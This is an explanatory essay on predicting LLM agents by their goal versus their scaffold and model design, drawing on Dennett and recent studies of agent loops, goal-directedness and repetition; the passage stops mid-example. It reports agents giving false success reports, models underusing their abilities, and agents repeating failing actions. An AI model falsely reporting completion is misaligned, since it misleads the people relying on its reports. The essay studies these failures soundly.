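# Agent failures where attributing goals overpredicts competence

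## What is the difference between predicting an agent by its goal and by its design?

An LLM agent is a large language model that runs in a loop, in which it chooses an action, sees the result and chooses again. The software around the model, which builds its input, runs its tools and decides when the loop ends, is the scaffold (many engineers say "harness"). People who give an agent a task, such as writing code, searching the web or filling in a form, can predict what it will do from its goal or from its design. A goal-level prediction assumes that the agent acts sensibly on its beliefs to reach its goal. A design-level prediction starts from how the scaffold and the model work, and from their known limits. The two predictions often agree, but they tend to differ when something goes wrong in the middle of a task.

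Suppose an office manager tells an agent to book a meeting room for Thursday at two o'clock. The agent fills in the booking form and presses the confirm button, but the page shows an error: "Something went wrong, please try again." A sensible assistant who wanted the room would try once more, then check the calendar in case the first attempt had worked, then try another room or call the number on the page. At worst, the assistant would report that there is no room yet. Expecting the agent to do the same is a goal-level prediction, and most people make it without noticing.

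Predicting this invented agent by its design requires some facts about how it works. Its scaffold pastes the text of every page, including error messages, into the model's input. It allows forty steps, ends the run as soon as the model writes a message with no further action in it, and never checks the calendar. Testers have found that the model tends to repeat whatever action already fills its recent input, and to end long runs with a cheerful summary. Someone who knew all this would expect the agent to press the button again, perhaps thirty times, or else to stop and report that it has booked the room, leaving the manager to find out on Thursday that it hasn't.

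The design-level forecast is less definite, since it leaves a couple of outcomes open. But it would change if a developer added a few lines of code that check the calendar before the run can end. The goal-level forecast would not reflect this relevant change, because the goal would be the same.

### Dennett's three stances

In *Intentional Systems*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett (1971) asked how someone playing against a chess computer might predict its moves, and described three strategies, which he called stances.

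From the physical stance, people predict what a machine will do from its actual physical state and the laws of nature. This could in principle predict a chess computer's moves, but there are far too many variables to do it in practice. People mostly use the physical stance for breakdowns, as when they predict that typing will do nothing because the machine isn't plugged in.

A predictor using the design stance ignores what a thing is made of and assumes it will behave as designed. Someone who has a chess computer's program can work out its reply to any move by following the instructions. In *True Believers*, Dennett (1981) points out that almost anyone can tell when an alarm clock will ring by glancing at the outside, without knowing whether a spring or a battery drives it. The prediction holds as long as nothing breaks. Predicting what a clock filled with liquid helium will do requires physics.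 The design can also be described in more or less detail, so a chess computer's parts may be treated as strategy-generators, multipliers or transistors.

Predicting an agent by its goal means taking what Dennett calls the intentional stance. The predictor treats the agent as rational, works out what it ought to believe given its situation and purpose, works out what it ought to want, and then predicts that it will act on those beliefs to further its goals. Dennett's working rule for beliefs is to assume that the system believes every truth relevant to its interests that its experience has so far made available. He concedes that this ascribes somewhat too much, since people forget even important things. Under this rule, the predictor assumes the booking agent believes that its first attempt produced an error and that no confirmation has arrived, and can then easily infer the sensible next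 steps.

The forum essay *Grokking the Intentional Stance* describes a house-cleaning robot in three ways. The physical stance is based on its gears, the design stance on its processor and memory or its user interface, and the intentional stance on its beliefs and desires.

Attributing beliefs and desires to a program is useful because often nobody can predict what it will do by reading its code. Dennett thought that the best chess computers of 1971 were already too complex for even their own designers to predict from the design stance. The intentional stance doesn't require access to the code, and it rules out many possibilities. In a typical chess position, perhaps only half a dozen of the many legal moves have anything to recommend them. Similarly, the booking agent will very probably open the booking page and not the weather forecast. *The Intentional Stance, LLMs Edition* defends the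 intentional stance as the best available tool for explaining what language models do, while granting that the other stances also apply to them. That view has some merit, because no one can trace a large model's arithmetic by hand to its next word, so a design-level prediction of an LLM agent is always rough.

According to Dennett, a chess player who predicts a computer's moves from the intentional stance assumes that the machine will function as designed and that the design is optimal, so the computer will choose the most rational move. "Rational" here means only optimally designed relative to a goal. A malfunction will upset predictions from both the design stance and the intentional stance. Any weakness in the design will also upset an intentional prediction, and such weaknesses are in principle invisible from the intentional stance.

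Predicting an agent by its goal requires assuming that it draws the obvious conclusions from its beliefs. Without that assumption, the predictor cannot rule out that the agent will do something utterly stupid, and so cannot predict anything. Because a goal-based prediction starts by assuming full competence, its errors about an imperfect system's competence tend to be overestimates.

Stephen Stich, a critic of the rationality assumption, also points out in *Dennett on Intentional Systems* (2011) that one intentional description fits indefinitely many programs. He retells Dennett's example of two robots modelled on a woman called Mary. Ruth copies Mary's internal processes as closely as you like. Sally produces the same outputs from the same inputs by a different computation, so her delays and errors may not match Mary's. Both robots have the same intentional description. This matters little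 for predicting roughly what Mary would do, but it matters more for predicting which of two booking agents will fail, only one of which has a calendar check in its scaffold.

### When a predictor should give up on rationality

Dennett starts by assuming that an agent is ideally rational and revises downward as circumstances dictate, without claiming that anything is perfectly rational. But he observes that when a prediction about a person fails, we first adjust what we think the person knew (he can't have heard; perhaps he doesn't speak English) or how much he cared, and only then question his rationality as a whole. When an LLM agent fails to follow an instruction, missing information is sometimes the correct explanation, because the instruction is no longer in the model's input.

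If the failures continue, the predictor needs more and more excuses for them. Dennett imagines a creature that reasons from "if A then B" and "A" to "B" on some subjects but not on others. A predictor could write a separate rule for each subject, but each such patch makes the intentional prediction more cumbersome and less decisive. Eventually the predictor drops the assumption of rationality and predicts from the design stance instead. (Adding an agent's limits to the description of its goal is a patch of this kind, and may or may not be worth the trouble.) If the parts turn out to be malfunctioning, the predictor moves to the physical stance.

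Any behaviour can be explained by a goal, without appeal to design, if the beliefs are chosen afterwards to fit. Dennett gives the example of a lectern treated as a rational agent that believes it stands at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to remain there. This correctly predicts that the lectern will stay put, but the prediction is worthless because everyone already knew what the lectern would do and tailored the beliefs to match. Similarly, if an agent has pressed a button thirty times, one can always say it believed the next press would work. A goal-based prediction counts only if the goal and beliefs are specified before the run begins. In Dennett's view, we are free to choose a stance, but whether it succeeds is a matter of objective fact, which formal measures of goal-directedness try to quantify.

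### The parts of an LLM agent

A design-level prediction needs a design, and the basic one is simple enough to describe in full.

The core of the agent is the model, a program that takes in text (often images too) and produces text. Training fixes its internal numbers before the run starts. During the run, the model keeps nothing from one call to the next except what the scaffold puts back into its input. So the scaffold starts by assembling that input from the developer's standing instructions, the manager's request, and a description of each tool the model may use.

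The model then writes its output, which may contain a tool call. This is a short piece of text in an agreed format that names a tool and its settings, such as "press the button marked Confirm". The scaffold, not the model, carries out the call. It then appends the result, here the text of the error page, to the input and calls the model again with the longer input.

The record of a run cannot grow indefinitely, because a model can take in only a limited amount of text at each step, called its context window. When the record nears that limit, the scaffold has to shorten it. It may cut old steps or use compaction, which replaces the earlier part of the run with a summary. The model then loses access to anything the summary omits, unless a tool can retrieve it. Dennett's rule for ascribing beliefs therefore needs care here. What the agent's "experience has made available" is whatever its current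 input contains or its tools can still reach, which may be much less than everything it has processed since the run began.

The loop ends when a stop condition holds. A common condition is that the model's output contains no tool call. Others are a cap on steps, time or money, or a special tool that the model calls to declare itself finished. Some scaffolds also test the result, for example by running a program's test suite. The tool-call rule alone depends only on the form of the output, so any text without a tool call ends the loop, even if it has nothing to do with the task.

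The last output becomes the final message, which the user reads as a report. The model produces it from the text in its input, like every earlier output, and nothing in the basic loop checks it against the state of the world. The full record of a run, including its inputs, actions, tool results and final message, is called the trajectory. Most systems pick their words partly at random, so two runs from the same starting point can have different trajectories, and a design-level forecast will usually have to be about how often something happens.

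### What "works as designed" means for an agent

Dennett's design stance assumes that a system works as designed. It is clear what this means for an alarm clock, but not for the booking agent. When the agent presses its button for the thirtieth time, the scaffold is still pasting in the error, running the tool and counting the steps, exactly as its code specifies. The manager's plan for Thursday has failed even though nothing in the system has broken.

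*The Design Stance and Its Artefacts* (Vermaas, Carrara and colleagues, 2010) traces the difficulty to an ambiguity in Dennett's writing. Sometimes taking the design stance means only assigning functions to a thing's parts relative to some purpose, and one need not consider its maker. Someone who uses an old iron as a doorstop, for example, can ignore what the manufacturer intended. At other times Dennett seems to ask what the designers intended, which means taking the intentional stance toward them. Vermaas and colleagues would keep both versions under separate names.

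The definition of "design" matters a lot for LLM agents. If the design is what the makers meant the agent to do, then the booking agent is designed to book rooms, and a "design-level" predictor will forecast that it books the room. This is the same optimistic forecast we get by attributing a goal to the agent. *Making the “stance” explicit*, a short forum post on how people talk about AI systems, describes the design stance in roughly these terms, as explanation by what a system was made to do. It also warns that people easily slip from the fact that training pushed a system towards high reward to the conclusion that reward is the system's goal. That conclusion may be true, but it does not follow from how the system was trained.

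A useful design-level prediction is based on what the code does with a given input, whether or not anyone intended it. This extends Dennett's design stance slightly, because his two assumptions from 1971 already distinguish a machine that breaks from one that runs exactly as designed but was designed poorly.

Applying the design stance to the model is more of a stretch than applying it to the scaffold. A developer can read the forty-step cap in the scaffold's code, but nobody wrote the model's habits line by line, and nobody can yet read most of them from its internal numbers. People know about them from tests. Dennett provides a precedent for treating such test results as facts about design. When someone proves unpredictable as a rational agent, but others have gathered plenty of evidence about how that person responds, they can adopt what he calls "a species of design stance". His example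 is an asylum attendant managing a patient who obsessively does the opposite of whatever anyone suggests. The attendant can work from this pattern without knowing the mechanism behind it. A model's known limits can be used in the same way. They belong to the system rather than the task, since a tendency to repeat recent actions can appear both in booking rooms and in repairing code. They are also not facts for the physical stance, because every chip is working properly.

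Explaining a failure by a limit in the agent's design can be circular. "It reported a success that never happened because it has a tendency to report successes that never happened" is no better than the explanation of Molière's doctor, who credited a sleeping powder with a sleep-inducing power. Dennett uses that comparison to convey the behaviourist B. F. Skinner's suspicion that talk of beliefs and desires is empty, and the same objection can apply to talk of limits. To avoid this, a limit should count as a design-level fact only if someone measured it beforehand, on other runs, and stated it precisely enough that the new run could prove it wrong. Even then it may go out of date, because a limit that testers found in one model need not hold for its successor.

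### Overpredicting competence

Overpredicting an agent's competence means expecting more success, correction or persistence than it then shows, based on its assumed goal. An agent can fail without anyone having overpredicted it. If the booking system is down all week, someone who knows this and predicts from the goal will expect the agent to book no room and to say so honestly, and that forecast may be right. It would be an overprediction to expect the agent to check the calendar when it doesn't. Competence can also be underpredicted, as when someone expects an agent to press the button thirty times and it finds the telephone number instead.

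Five kinds of failure in LLM agents invite overprediction:

- In a loop failure, the agent repeats actions without making progress.
- In goal abandonment, the agent gives up or replaces its assigned goal although the statement of that goal is still in the model's input.
- In a compounding error, later steps reuse and enlarge an early mistake, such as a wrong date for Thursday.
- In a false success, the agent claims that the task is complete when the state of the environment shows that it is not.
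- In the loss of an instruction, something the user or developer asked for drops out of the model's input, for instance during compaction, and the agent carries on without it.

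## How can one tell which prediction was better?

A goal-level or design-level prediction counts only if someone makes it before the run. If the booking agent reports a room it never booked, an analyst can afterwards cite its tendency to end on a cheerful summary, and if it presses the button forty times, its tendency to repeat itself. Because the analyst can explain either outcome afterwards, the explanation doesn't show that anyone could have predicted the one that occurred.

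A fair test starts with a list of possible endings, written so that every run fits exactly one, and each forecaster gives every ending a probability. They also agree beforehand on the task, the model, the scaffold, the step limit and how to tell which ending occurred. In the booking case, somebody has to check the calendar, because relying on the agent's final message would count every false success as a completed task.

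### Scoring the two forecasts

The logarithmic score is a standard way to grade probabilities. It takes the probability p that a forecaster gave to the ending that occurred in each run, and adds up the natural logarithms:

score = ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ

Scores are zero or negative, and closer to zero is better. An ending that the forecaster gave a 50% chance adds −0.69 to the score when it happens, and one given a 3% chance adds −3.51. If an ending given no chance happens, the score becomes minus infinity, so it is unwise to rule anything out. Forecasters get the best score on average by stating the probabilities they really believe.

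The figures in this example are invented. Two people forecast how the booking agent's runs will end, then run it twenty times. One predicts from the agent's goal. The other knows that the scaffold never checks the calendar and that the model tends to repeat itself, so considers false successes and loops more likely.

| Ending | Runs | Goal-level forecast | Design-level forecast | Goal-level score | Design-level score |
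|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completed | 9 | 0.80 | 0.50 | −2.01 | −6.24 |
| Admitted failure | 2 | 0.15 | 0.15 | −3.79 | −3.79 |
| False success | 6 | 0.03 | 0.20 | −21.04 | −9.66 |
| Loop | 3 | 0.02 | 0.15 | −11.74 | −5.69 |
| Total | 20 | 1.00 | 1.00 | −38.6 | −25.4 |

The design-level forecast scored better by 13.2. Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying probabilities, so if the runs are independent, the design-level forecaster gave this record of twenty runs about 540,000 times the probability that the goal-level forecaster gave it. The goal-level forecaster scored worse by 17.4 on the false successes and loops, and better by 4.2 on the completed runs. Counting only correct best guesses would have shown a tie, because both forecasters thought completion was the most likely outcome and both were right nine times out of twenty.

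Someone who knew nothing and gave each ending 25% would have scored −27.7, which is better than the goal-level forecast. The design-level forecast scored only 2.3 higher than that uniform guess, but there was little more to gain, since even a forecast made in hindsight from the actual frequencies would have scored −24.7.

The agent may still have had the goal of booking a room, and other forecasts based on that goal could have scored better. The 0.80 does not follow from the goal alone, and a more cautious person who gave the four endings probabilities of 0.60, 0.20, 0.10 and 0.10 would have scored −28.5. But if that person was cautious because they knew how LLM agents usually fail, they were using design-level knowledge.

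Twenty runs of one task are also weak evidence about other tasks. If the booking site was faulty all afternoon, the runs share a cause and the figure of 540,000 is far too high. If the scaffold had included a calendar check, the runs might have ended in 16 completions, 3 admitted failures and 1 false success. The same goal-level forecast would then have scored −12.8, better than the design-level forecast's −18.4, though a design-level forecaster who knew about the check would have changed the forecast. The comparison also omits a forecast based only on how often earlier runs ended in each outcome.

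### Formal tests of whether a system has a goal

*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) uses the same logarithmic scores to decide whether a system is better described as a "device" or an "agent". A device maps inputs straight to outputs, as in "if the room is too cold, start heating". An agent acts to achieve a goal, as in "keep the room near the set temperature". A thermostat fits both descriptions about equally well. The network that picks moves in the Go program AlphaGo is purely reactive, but "it wants to win at Go" is a far shorter description of it than a list of its internal numbers.

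Their observer begins with even odds and a range of possible devices and goals, each with a weight that the observer sets in advance. After watching the system, the observer applies Bayes' rule:

P(agent | behaviour) = A / (A + D)

A is the weighted average, over all the goals, of the probability that each goal description assigned to the observed actions. D is the same average for the devices. The observer cannot pick the best-fitting goal at the end, because the average also includes the goals that fitted badly, which lower it.

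Orseau and colleagues tried this on a triangle moving through a small grid with walls and four coloured balloons. The agent description treated each balloon as a possible goal and allowed for mistakes at an unknown rate. The device description assumed that the triangle reacted only to the square in front of it and its own last move. When the triangle ran in circles for 25 steps, the device description scored better, at −18.0 against −37.5. When it went straight to the magenta balloon, the agent description scored better, at −11.3 against −18.2. The agent description also scored better, at −72.0 against −83.5, when the triangle took 66 steps to reach a balloon 36 steps away. Clumsiness alone therefore does not rule out a goal description, provided the description allows for mistakes from the start.

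In another run, the triangle headed for one balloon, then turned round and went to a different one. With a single fixed goal, the agent description scored −92.1, well below the device description's −64.5. Orseau and colleagues then allowed the goal to change with probability 1/(t + 1) at step t, and the score rose to −30.3. This revision is legitimate because a general rule set the chance of a switch at every step, and each switch lowered the score a little. An analyst who watches the run and then adds a change of goal at the right moment gets the same fit without that reduction in score.

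Even if the device model predicted better, that would not show that design-level prediction is better. Orseau and colleagues set the design stance aside and treat devices as tables of reactions, and nothing in such a table corresponds to a step limit or a missing calendar check.

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, take up Dennett's idea that a goal is worth attributing if it helps to predict behaviour, and measure how much it helps. They model an imperfect goal-seeker that picks an action a with probability p(a) proportional to exp(β × U(a)). Here U(a) is how well the action is expected to serve the goal, and β is how reliably the goal-seeker prefers better actions. It acts at random when β is zero and perfectly when β is infinite. For one choice among n actions, their measure is

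MEG = the maximum over β of the average of [ln p(a) − ln(1/n)]

where the average runs over what the system actually does. MEG stands for maximum entropy goal-directedness. Over a series of choices the terms add up, and U(a) takes later steps into account.

Their example is a mouse with cheese to its left or right. If the mouse goes towards the cheese 80% of the time, the best-fitting β also gives that move a probability of 80%, and the average score is −0.50. A coin toss scores −0.69, so MEG, the difference between the two, is 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese and one that always runs away from it both have the maximum MEG of 0.69, because their behaviour depends on the cheese just as much.

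MEG cannot detect an overprediction of competence, because it fits β to the behaviour. Suppose a mouse gets the cheese 80% of the time. Someone who was sure that it wanted the cheese, and so forecast a 99% chance of success, would get an average log score of −0.93, which is worse than forecasting 50% every time. Attributing the goal improves predictions of this mouse only if the forecaster doesn't greatly overestimate how often it succeeds.

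MacDermott and colleagues also found that MEG fell as they enlarged the target area in a small grid world, because many ways of behaving succeed at an easy task. A test of the two forecasts likewise needs tasks on which they differ. The choice of goal also matters, because any system with fixed behaviour gets the maximum score if the "goal" may be its own actions, much as Dennett's lectern can be described as wanting to stay where it is. MacDermott and colleagues therefore say that measuring a language model's directedness towards its own text would reveal little.

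Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, doubt that any such measure can be objective. A mouse might want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just an end to its hunger. They conclude that a score only measures how well a formal model fits the system. That is enough for comparing forecasts, but their objection means that forecasters must state the goal exactly, because "book a room" and "leave the manager satisfied" lead to different predictions once the error page appears.

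### Why an agent falls short of its goal

Rajcic and Søgaard also complain that MacDermott and colleagues conflate having a goal with being able to reach it. An agent may fall short because it lacks an ability, because it has the ability but doesn't use it, or because it is pursuing something else. Suppose the booking agent never checks the calendar. It may be unable to read the calendar page. It may read calendars well when asked, but not open them during a booking. Or its training may have pushed it towards short runs, and checking would take extra steps.

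All three produce the same false success and the same log score, but they support different forecasts for the next run. For example, a simpler calendar page would help an agent that could not read the old one, but not an agent that never opens the page.

Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, separate missing abilities from unused ones. They define goal-directedness (GD) as

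GD = (actual result − random result) / (result with full use of abilities − random result)

A GD of 1 means the model did as well as its abilities allow, even if it did the task badly, and 0 means it did no better than chance. In an invented example, if random choices give a tower 15 cm high, full use of the model's abilities would give 17 cm, and the model builds one of 16 cm, its GD is 0.5.

The tasks involve three, four or five blocks, each between 5 and 10 cm high. In the information-gathering task, the model has to build the tallest possible tower from two of the blocks. It can measure a block as often as it likes, but each reading is typically off by about a tenth of the block's height. To find out what the model can do, Everitt and colleagues separately asked it to estimate the height of one block and recorded its errors. They then simulated a builder that makes errors of that size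 and always stacks the two blocks that seem tallest.

In a second task, the model knows the heights and has to divide the blocks into two towers as equal in height as possible. In a third, it also has to build them, while the environment replaces 20% of its actions with random ones and sometimes inserts a Wikipedia passage as a distraction. The last task combines measuring, planning and building. In March and April 2025, the team tested eight Google, OpenAI and Anthropic models, ranging from GPT-3.5 Turbo to Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They ran each task 30 times for each number of blocks.

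Most of the models did not fully use their abilities. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest, but even they seemed to fall somewhat short when measuring blocks was part of a larger task. In such tasks, every model took fewer measurements per block than when measuring was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each of five blocks once and noted that it should probably measure again, but built a poor pair of towers without doing so. Two of its readings were 10.17 and 10.29 cm, a difference much smaller than the usual error.

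No model did the full building task perfectly, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash still had very high GD because they built about as well in it as they did when building was all they had to do. GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o were nearly perfect when they only had to build, but did no better than the others at the full task, so their GD was lower.

Long inputs often make models perform worse, but this did not fully explain the drop. When Everitt and colleagues took the Gemini models through the same measurements one at a time within a single long conversation, the models generally did better than when they had to manage the whole task themselves. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" also improved its results, but it still performed below its abilities.

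The "full use" figure is in effect a forecast from the goal that already allows for the model's measured abilities, and for most models it was still too high. But the study probably understates overprediction for LLM agents in general, because the researchers left out runs that did not finish within a reasonable number of steps, usually about a hundred, which removes many of the worst loops. The models also worked without an elaborate scaffold, and the researchers measured effort only towards the goal in the prompt. They acknowledge that training for short answers or quick completion might compete with careful measuring, so some of what looks like unused ability may be the model pursuing something else.

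An agent may also pursue its goal sensibly while being wrong about its surroundings. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (February 2026), Arghal, Chen and colleagues examined how a model represents its surroundings. They had GPT-OSS-20B, a small OpenAI model with freely available weights, walk to a goal square in grids that it could see in full. On 7 × 7 grids, 97.3% of its moves were the best available, compared with 78.7% on 15 × 15 grids. The researchers then trained a small classifier to infer what the model represented at each square from its internal activity.

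The recovered maps were imprecise, with about 70% of the squares correct and the agent and the goal within about two squares of their true positions. But on average, 57.9% of the model's bad moves would have been good if its map had been correct. The share ranged from 37.4% in mazes to 88.4% in grids with few walls. An observer who saw only the moves might have attributed these mistakes to a weak pursuit of the goal.

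This evidence is suggestive but not conclusive. Because there are only four possible moves, some bad moves will fit an imprecise map by chance. The model's moves also fitted the true grid better overall than they fitted the recovered map (about 87% against 82.5%). When the researchers directly altered the model's internal activity, its moves changed only if they altered every layer at once, so nobody has yet shown that the maps guide the moves.

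Arghal and colleagues also found signs that something other than the assigned goal can attract a model. In some grids, they placed a key but no door. The model still reached the goal in 98.9% of runs, but it picked up the useless key in 17%, and 75% of its bad moves took it towards the key. They suggest that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games. A forecaster who knew only the assigned goal would have no reason to expect this detour.

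### Has anyone compared the two forecasts on LLM agents?

A brief search found no study that fixed goal-level and design-level forecasts for LLM agents in advance and then compared their accuracy. The closest work tests one part of goal-level prediction, the attribution of beliefs. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) asked models 16 questions about each of 500 cases in three areas. In the medical cases, for example, the models estimated how likely a patient was to have chronic kidney disease and decided whether to test for it.

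Smolin and Wilder inferred a single number between 0 and 1 from some of a model's answers, interpreted it as the model's degree of belief, and used it to predict the model's other answers. For the most capable models, the predictions put pairs of cases in the right order roughly 80% to 95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Weaker models were much less predictable. Two more flexible versions of the method, including one with two hidden numbers instead of one, did not predict detectably better.

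Attributing a belief to a capable model can predict its answers well, even on kinds of question not used to fit the method. But each answer is a single decision about a fixed set of facts. A model that gives consistent answers about a patient may still press the same button thirty times. These tests also involve no scaffold, so no one could base a rival prediction on one.

In a direct test, the design-level forecast would be harder to write down. According to *Studying Behavior of Agentic LLMs* (2026), a textbook chapter, even an engineer who knew everything about a model's architecture and training data might be unable to predict its responses. The forecaster would therefore have to estimate the chance of a loop from earlier runs.

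## Why do agents repeat actions that are not working?

LLM agents sometimes keep pressing the booking button after ten errors, when a sensible assistant would have stopped. They do this for two separate reasons. In a structural loop, the scaffold keeps calling the model as long as the model's output takes a certain form, and no effective limit ends the run. In a behavioural loop, the model keeps choosing the same action even though its input contains evidence that the action fails. Fixing one kind of loop does not fix the other. The booking agent's forty-step cap prevents an endless run, but the agent can still spend nearly all forty steps pressing one button.

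### Loops that the code allows to run for ever

Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Do Not Stop*, searched published code for structural loops. Their main example is a piece of scaffold that lets a model search the web. It works like this:

1. The code sends the whole message history to the model.
2. It reads a status field in the reply, which gives the reason the model stopped writing.
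3. If the reply contains a web-search call, the code adds the reply and a tool message to the history.
4. If the status field is empty or has the value "tool_calls", the code returns to step 1 with the longer history. Any other value ends the loop.

Whether a run reaches the code's exit depends entirely on what the model writes, because there is no cap on searches and no time limit. The "break" command inside step 3 only ends the pass through the tool calls in a single reply, so it doesn't stop the run.

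Whoever wrote this loop in effect relied on a goal-level prediction that the model, because it is trying to answer a question, will stop searching once it has enough information. That may be right for most requests, but Hou and colleagues advise developers not to count on it and to limit turns, retries and the size of the history.

Two other systems retry with no limit on the number of attempts. A planning program requests a plan from a model, discards any error from the code that reads the plan, and repeats the request until it gets a plan it can use. In a virtual assistant published by NVIDIA, when the model returns an empty reply, the scaffold adds the line "Respond with a real output." to the history and calls the model again.

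To find such cases, the team built IAL-SCAN (IAL stands for "infinite agentic loop"), a program that analyses an agent's code without running it. It translates projects built with eight common agent frameworks into one shared description of their loops, model calls, tool calls, growing records and limits. It then connects these parts into a graph, looks for cycles that repeat something costly or keep enlarging the record, and drops any cycle that has an effective limit. A cap on an inner agent's turns, for example, does not limit an outer loop that keeps restarting that agent.

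IAL-SCAN found 340 candidate unbounded loops in 6,549 repositories. A language model filtered these down to 74 findings, and the researchers confirmed 68 of them by hand, in 47 projects. Of the 68, 17 retried without a limit, 16 allowed unlimited tool calls, and 14 let several agents keep talking to each other indefinitely. The 47 projects are about 0.7% of the collection, but the true share is probably higher because the researchers found seven more loops that the scan had missed.

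These are loops that can run without limit, but IAL-SCAN never runs an agent, so the figures do not measure how often they do. The study also leaves out repetition that is not visible in the code. IAL-SCAN would not flag the booking agent, because its forty-step cap works. A forecaster who has read the scaffold knows what will happen if the model outputs another search call, but still has to estimate how likely that is.

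### How repeated text leads to more repetition

A language model writes text one small piece at a time, computing a probability for every possible next piece. In *Learning to Break the Loop*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022) measured how these probabilities change when the input already contains a repetition. For example, one can compare the probability of "oranges" after "I love" with its probability after "I love oranges. I love".

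In one experiment, researchers took 3,000 sentences, a third from books, a third from Wikipedia and a third made of random words, and fed each one to a model up to 100 times in a row. A single earlier occurrence of a sentence raised the probability of more than 90% of its words. With further repeats, the probability rose almost continuously until it levelled off. It rose fastest for sentences that were already probable, as text the model has just written usually is.

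Only about 0.02% of sentences in the Wikipedia articles the model learned from repeated the one before, so it did not learn to repeat itself by imitating people. Xu, Liu and colleagues suggest that it had learned to copy as a shortcut. Copying is often right, since an article that has named a person once will probably name them again, but the shortcut also applies to whole sentences, where it is nearly always wrong.

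Their model was tiny by current standards, but larger ones show the same effect. In one demonstration in *Understanding In-Context Learning from Repetitions* (2023), repeating the sentence "Answer is A" raised the probability of "A" after "Answer is" from 0.03 to almost 1. Ten repeats of a sentence made it much more probable in every model tested, whatever its size. *Why Full-Duplex Speech Models Collapse in Long Conversations* (2026) reports a similar effect in models that listen and speak at the same time. The more often the researchers inserted the word "purple" into conversations that had not contained it, the more often both models tested said it over the next 20 seconds.

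Models trained to reason can still get stuck repeating themselves. In *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025) gave problems from a high-school mathematics contest to several freely available reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer. They counted a response as looping if it contained the same stretch of 30 words or word-pieces at least 20 times. They also varied the temperature, which controls how random the choice of each word is. At zero, the model always writes the most probable word.

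Every reasoning model tested looped at low temperatures. A small model with 1.5 billion parameters looped in 76% of its responses, and a 32-billion-parameter model of the same family looped in 37%. Another small model, OpenThinker3-1.5B, looped on 51% of its attempts at the hardest problems and 13% at the easiest. Raising the temperature added randomness that broke most of the loops, but it didn't give the models a better next step, and the small models still wrote much longer answers than the larger model that had produced their training examples.

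In one case, OpenThinker3-1.5B had to work out a probability involving six two-letter words. It began sensibly, then kept restating how each word was formed and never got any further. The larger model, given the text written up to that point, continued from it and made good progress. Both models had the same problem and the same unfinished working, so nobody could have predicted from the goal which one would get stuck.

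Pipis and colleagues offer a simple account of how a model can come to favour a useless step. Suppose it learns from examples of n equally common situations. In each situation the examples take the right step with probability 1 − p, and the right step is different every time. With probability p they take an easy step, such as restating a known fact, which is the same in every situation. A model that cannot tell the situations apart does best in training by assigning these probabilities:

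easy step: p

each of the n right steps: (1 − p)/n

One test of this idea used small models that had to find their way along one of five paths. The training examples took the right step 70% of the time and went back to the start 30% of the time. A model that cannot tell the paths apart should divide the 70% among five possible steps, giving each only 14%, against 30% for going back. If it always takes the most probable step, it will go back to the start, even though the examples usually didn't, and then repeat this because it is in the same situation again. The small models did loop heavily at low temperatures.

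A model can also loop because it makes the same mistake each time it starts over. While counting the eight-digit numbers that fit a certain rule, OpenThinker3-1.5B made an error, reached a contradiction and started again, then repeated the error several times. Pipis and colleagues attribute this to small learned biases that push the model toward the same option whenever it faces a similar choice. Repetition makes either problem worse, because the more often a model has written a passage, the more confident it becomes in continuing it.

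An LLM agent's scaffold produces the kind of input in which this could happen. After ten failed presses, the booking agent's input contains ten nearly identical tool calls, each followed by the same error page. A person would see these failures as reasons to try something else, but for the model they are also examples of an error page being followed by another press. The same copying can carry a wrong date from one step to the next. Pressing the button again is also an easy step that fits any error, while the right alternative depends on whether there is a calendar, another room or a telephone number. This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is indirect because none of these four studies measured how an agent chooses its actions.

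### Repetition despite clear feedback

*ODYSSEYARENA* (Xu, Yan and colleagues, 2026) provides more direct evidence from tasks whose rules agents had to discover by trial and error. In one, the agent must turn on a set of lights, choosing one light at a time. A light responds only if a hidden condition holds, for example that light 2 is on and light 1 is off. Otherwise, the agent is told that the action failed but not why. In another task, the agent installs software packages until a project runs, and installing one package may remove or change others. The agents had up to 200 steps for the lights and 120 for the packages.

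Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview, the best of the more than 15 models tested, turned on all the lights in 44% of its runs, compared with 82% for people. When the researchers told it the rules, it succeeded every time. It could evidently pursue the goal and carry out a plan, so someone who had seen those successes might well have expected it to manage without the rules.

The researchers read through 47 of its failed runs and noted what had gone wrong. A run could have more than one problem:

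| Problem | Runs (of 47) |
|---|---|
| Settled early on a poor strategy without testing alternatives | 38 |
| Gathered useful information but failed to use it later | 27 |
| Kept repeating invalid actions despite explicit negative feedback | 13 |
| Could not form a plan | 2 |

The 13 runs in the third row are behavioural loops. They make up 28% of the failures examined, not of all runs, and later models may get stuck less often. Poor exploration was much more common. It misleads a goal-level predictor less obviously, because an agent can try something different at every step and still never test the idea that matters.

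Xu, Yan and colleagues also calculated a "loop ratio" for each model, the share of its actions that repeated the previous action in the same situation without making progress. Models with a higher ratio solved fewer tasks. Looping may not have caused the failures, because a model that cannot work out the rules will fail more and also have fewer new ideas to try. Always choosing the most probable word cannot explain the loops either, because the researchers set the temperature to 0.6.

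The scaffold may have contributed to the repetition because, to save space, it kept earlier actions and their results in the input but left out the model's earlier reasoning. An agent that had worked out why an action failed would have had to work it out again at the next step. The success rate also varied with the length of the record. On the package tasks, Gemini 3 Pro Preview succeeded in 66% of runs with a record of up to 200 turns, 77% with 100 turns and 71% with 50. A shorter record contains fewer old failures to copy, but it also makes useful facts easier to find, and these results cannot separate the two effects.

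### Eighty-one turns of waiting

An agent can also get stuck without seeing an error message. TheAgentCompany is a benchmark that places agents in a simulated software company. In one run, the agent had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, over the company chat where to find a code repository, then copy it and start a server.

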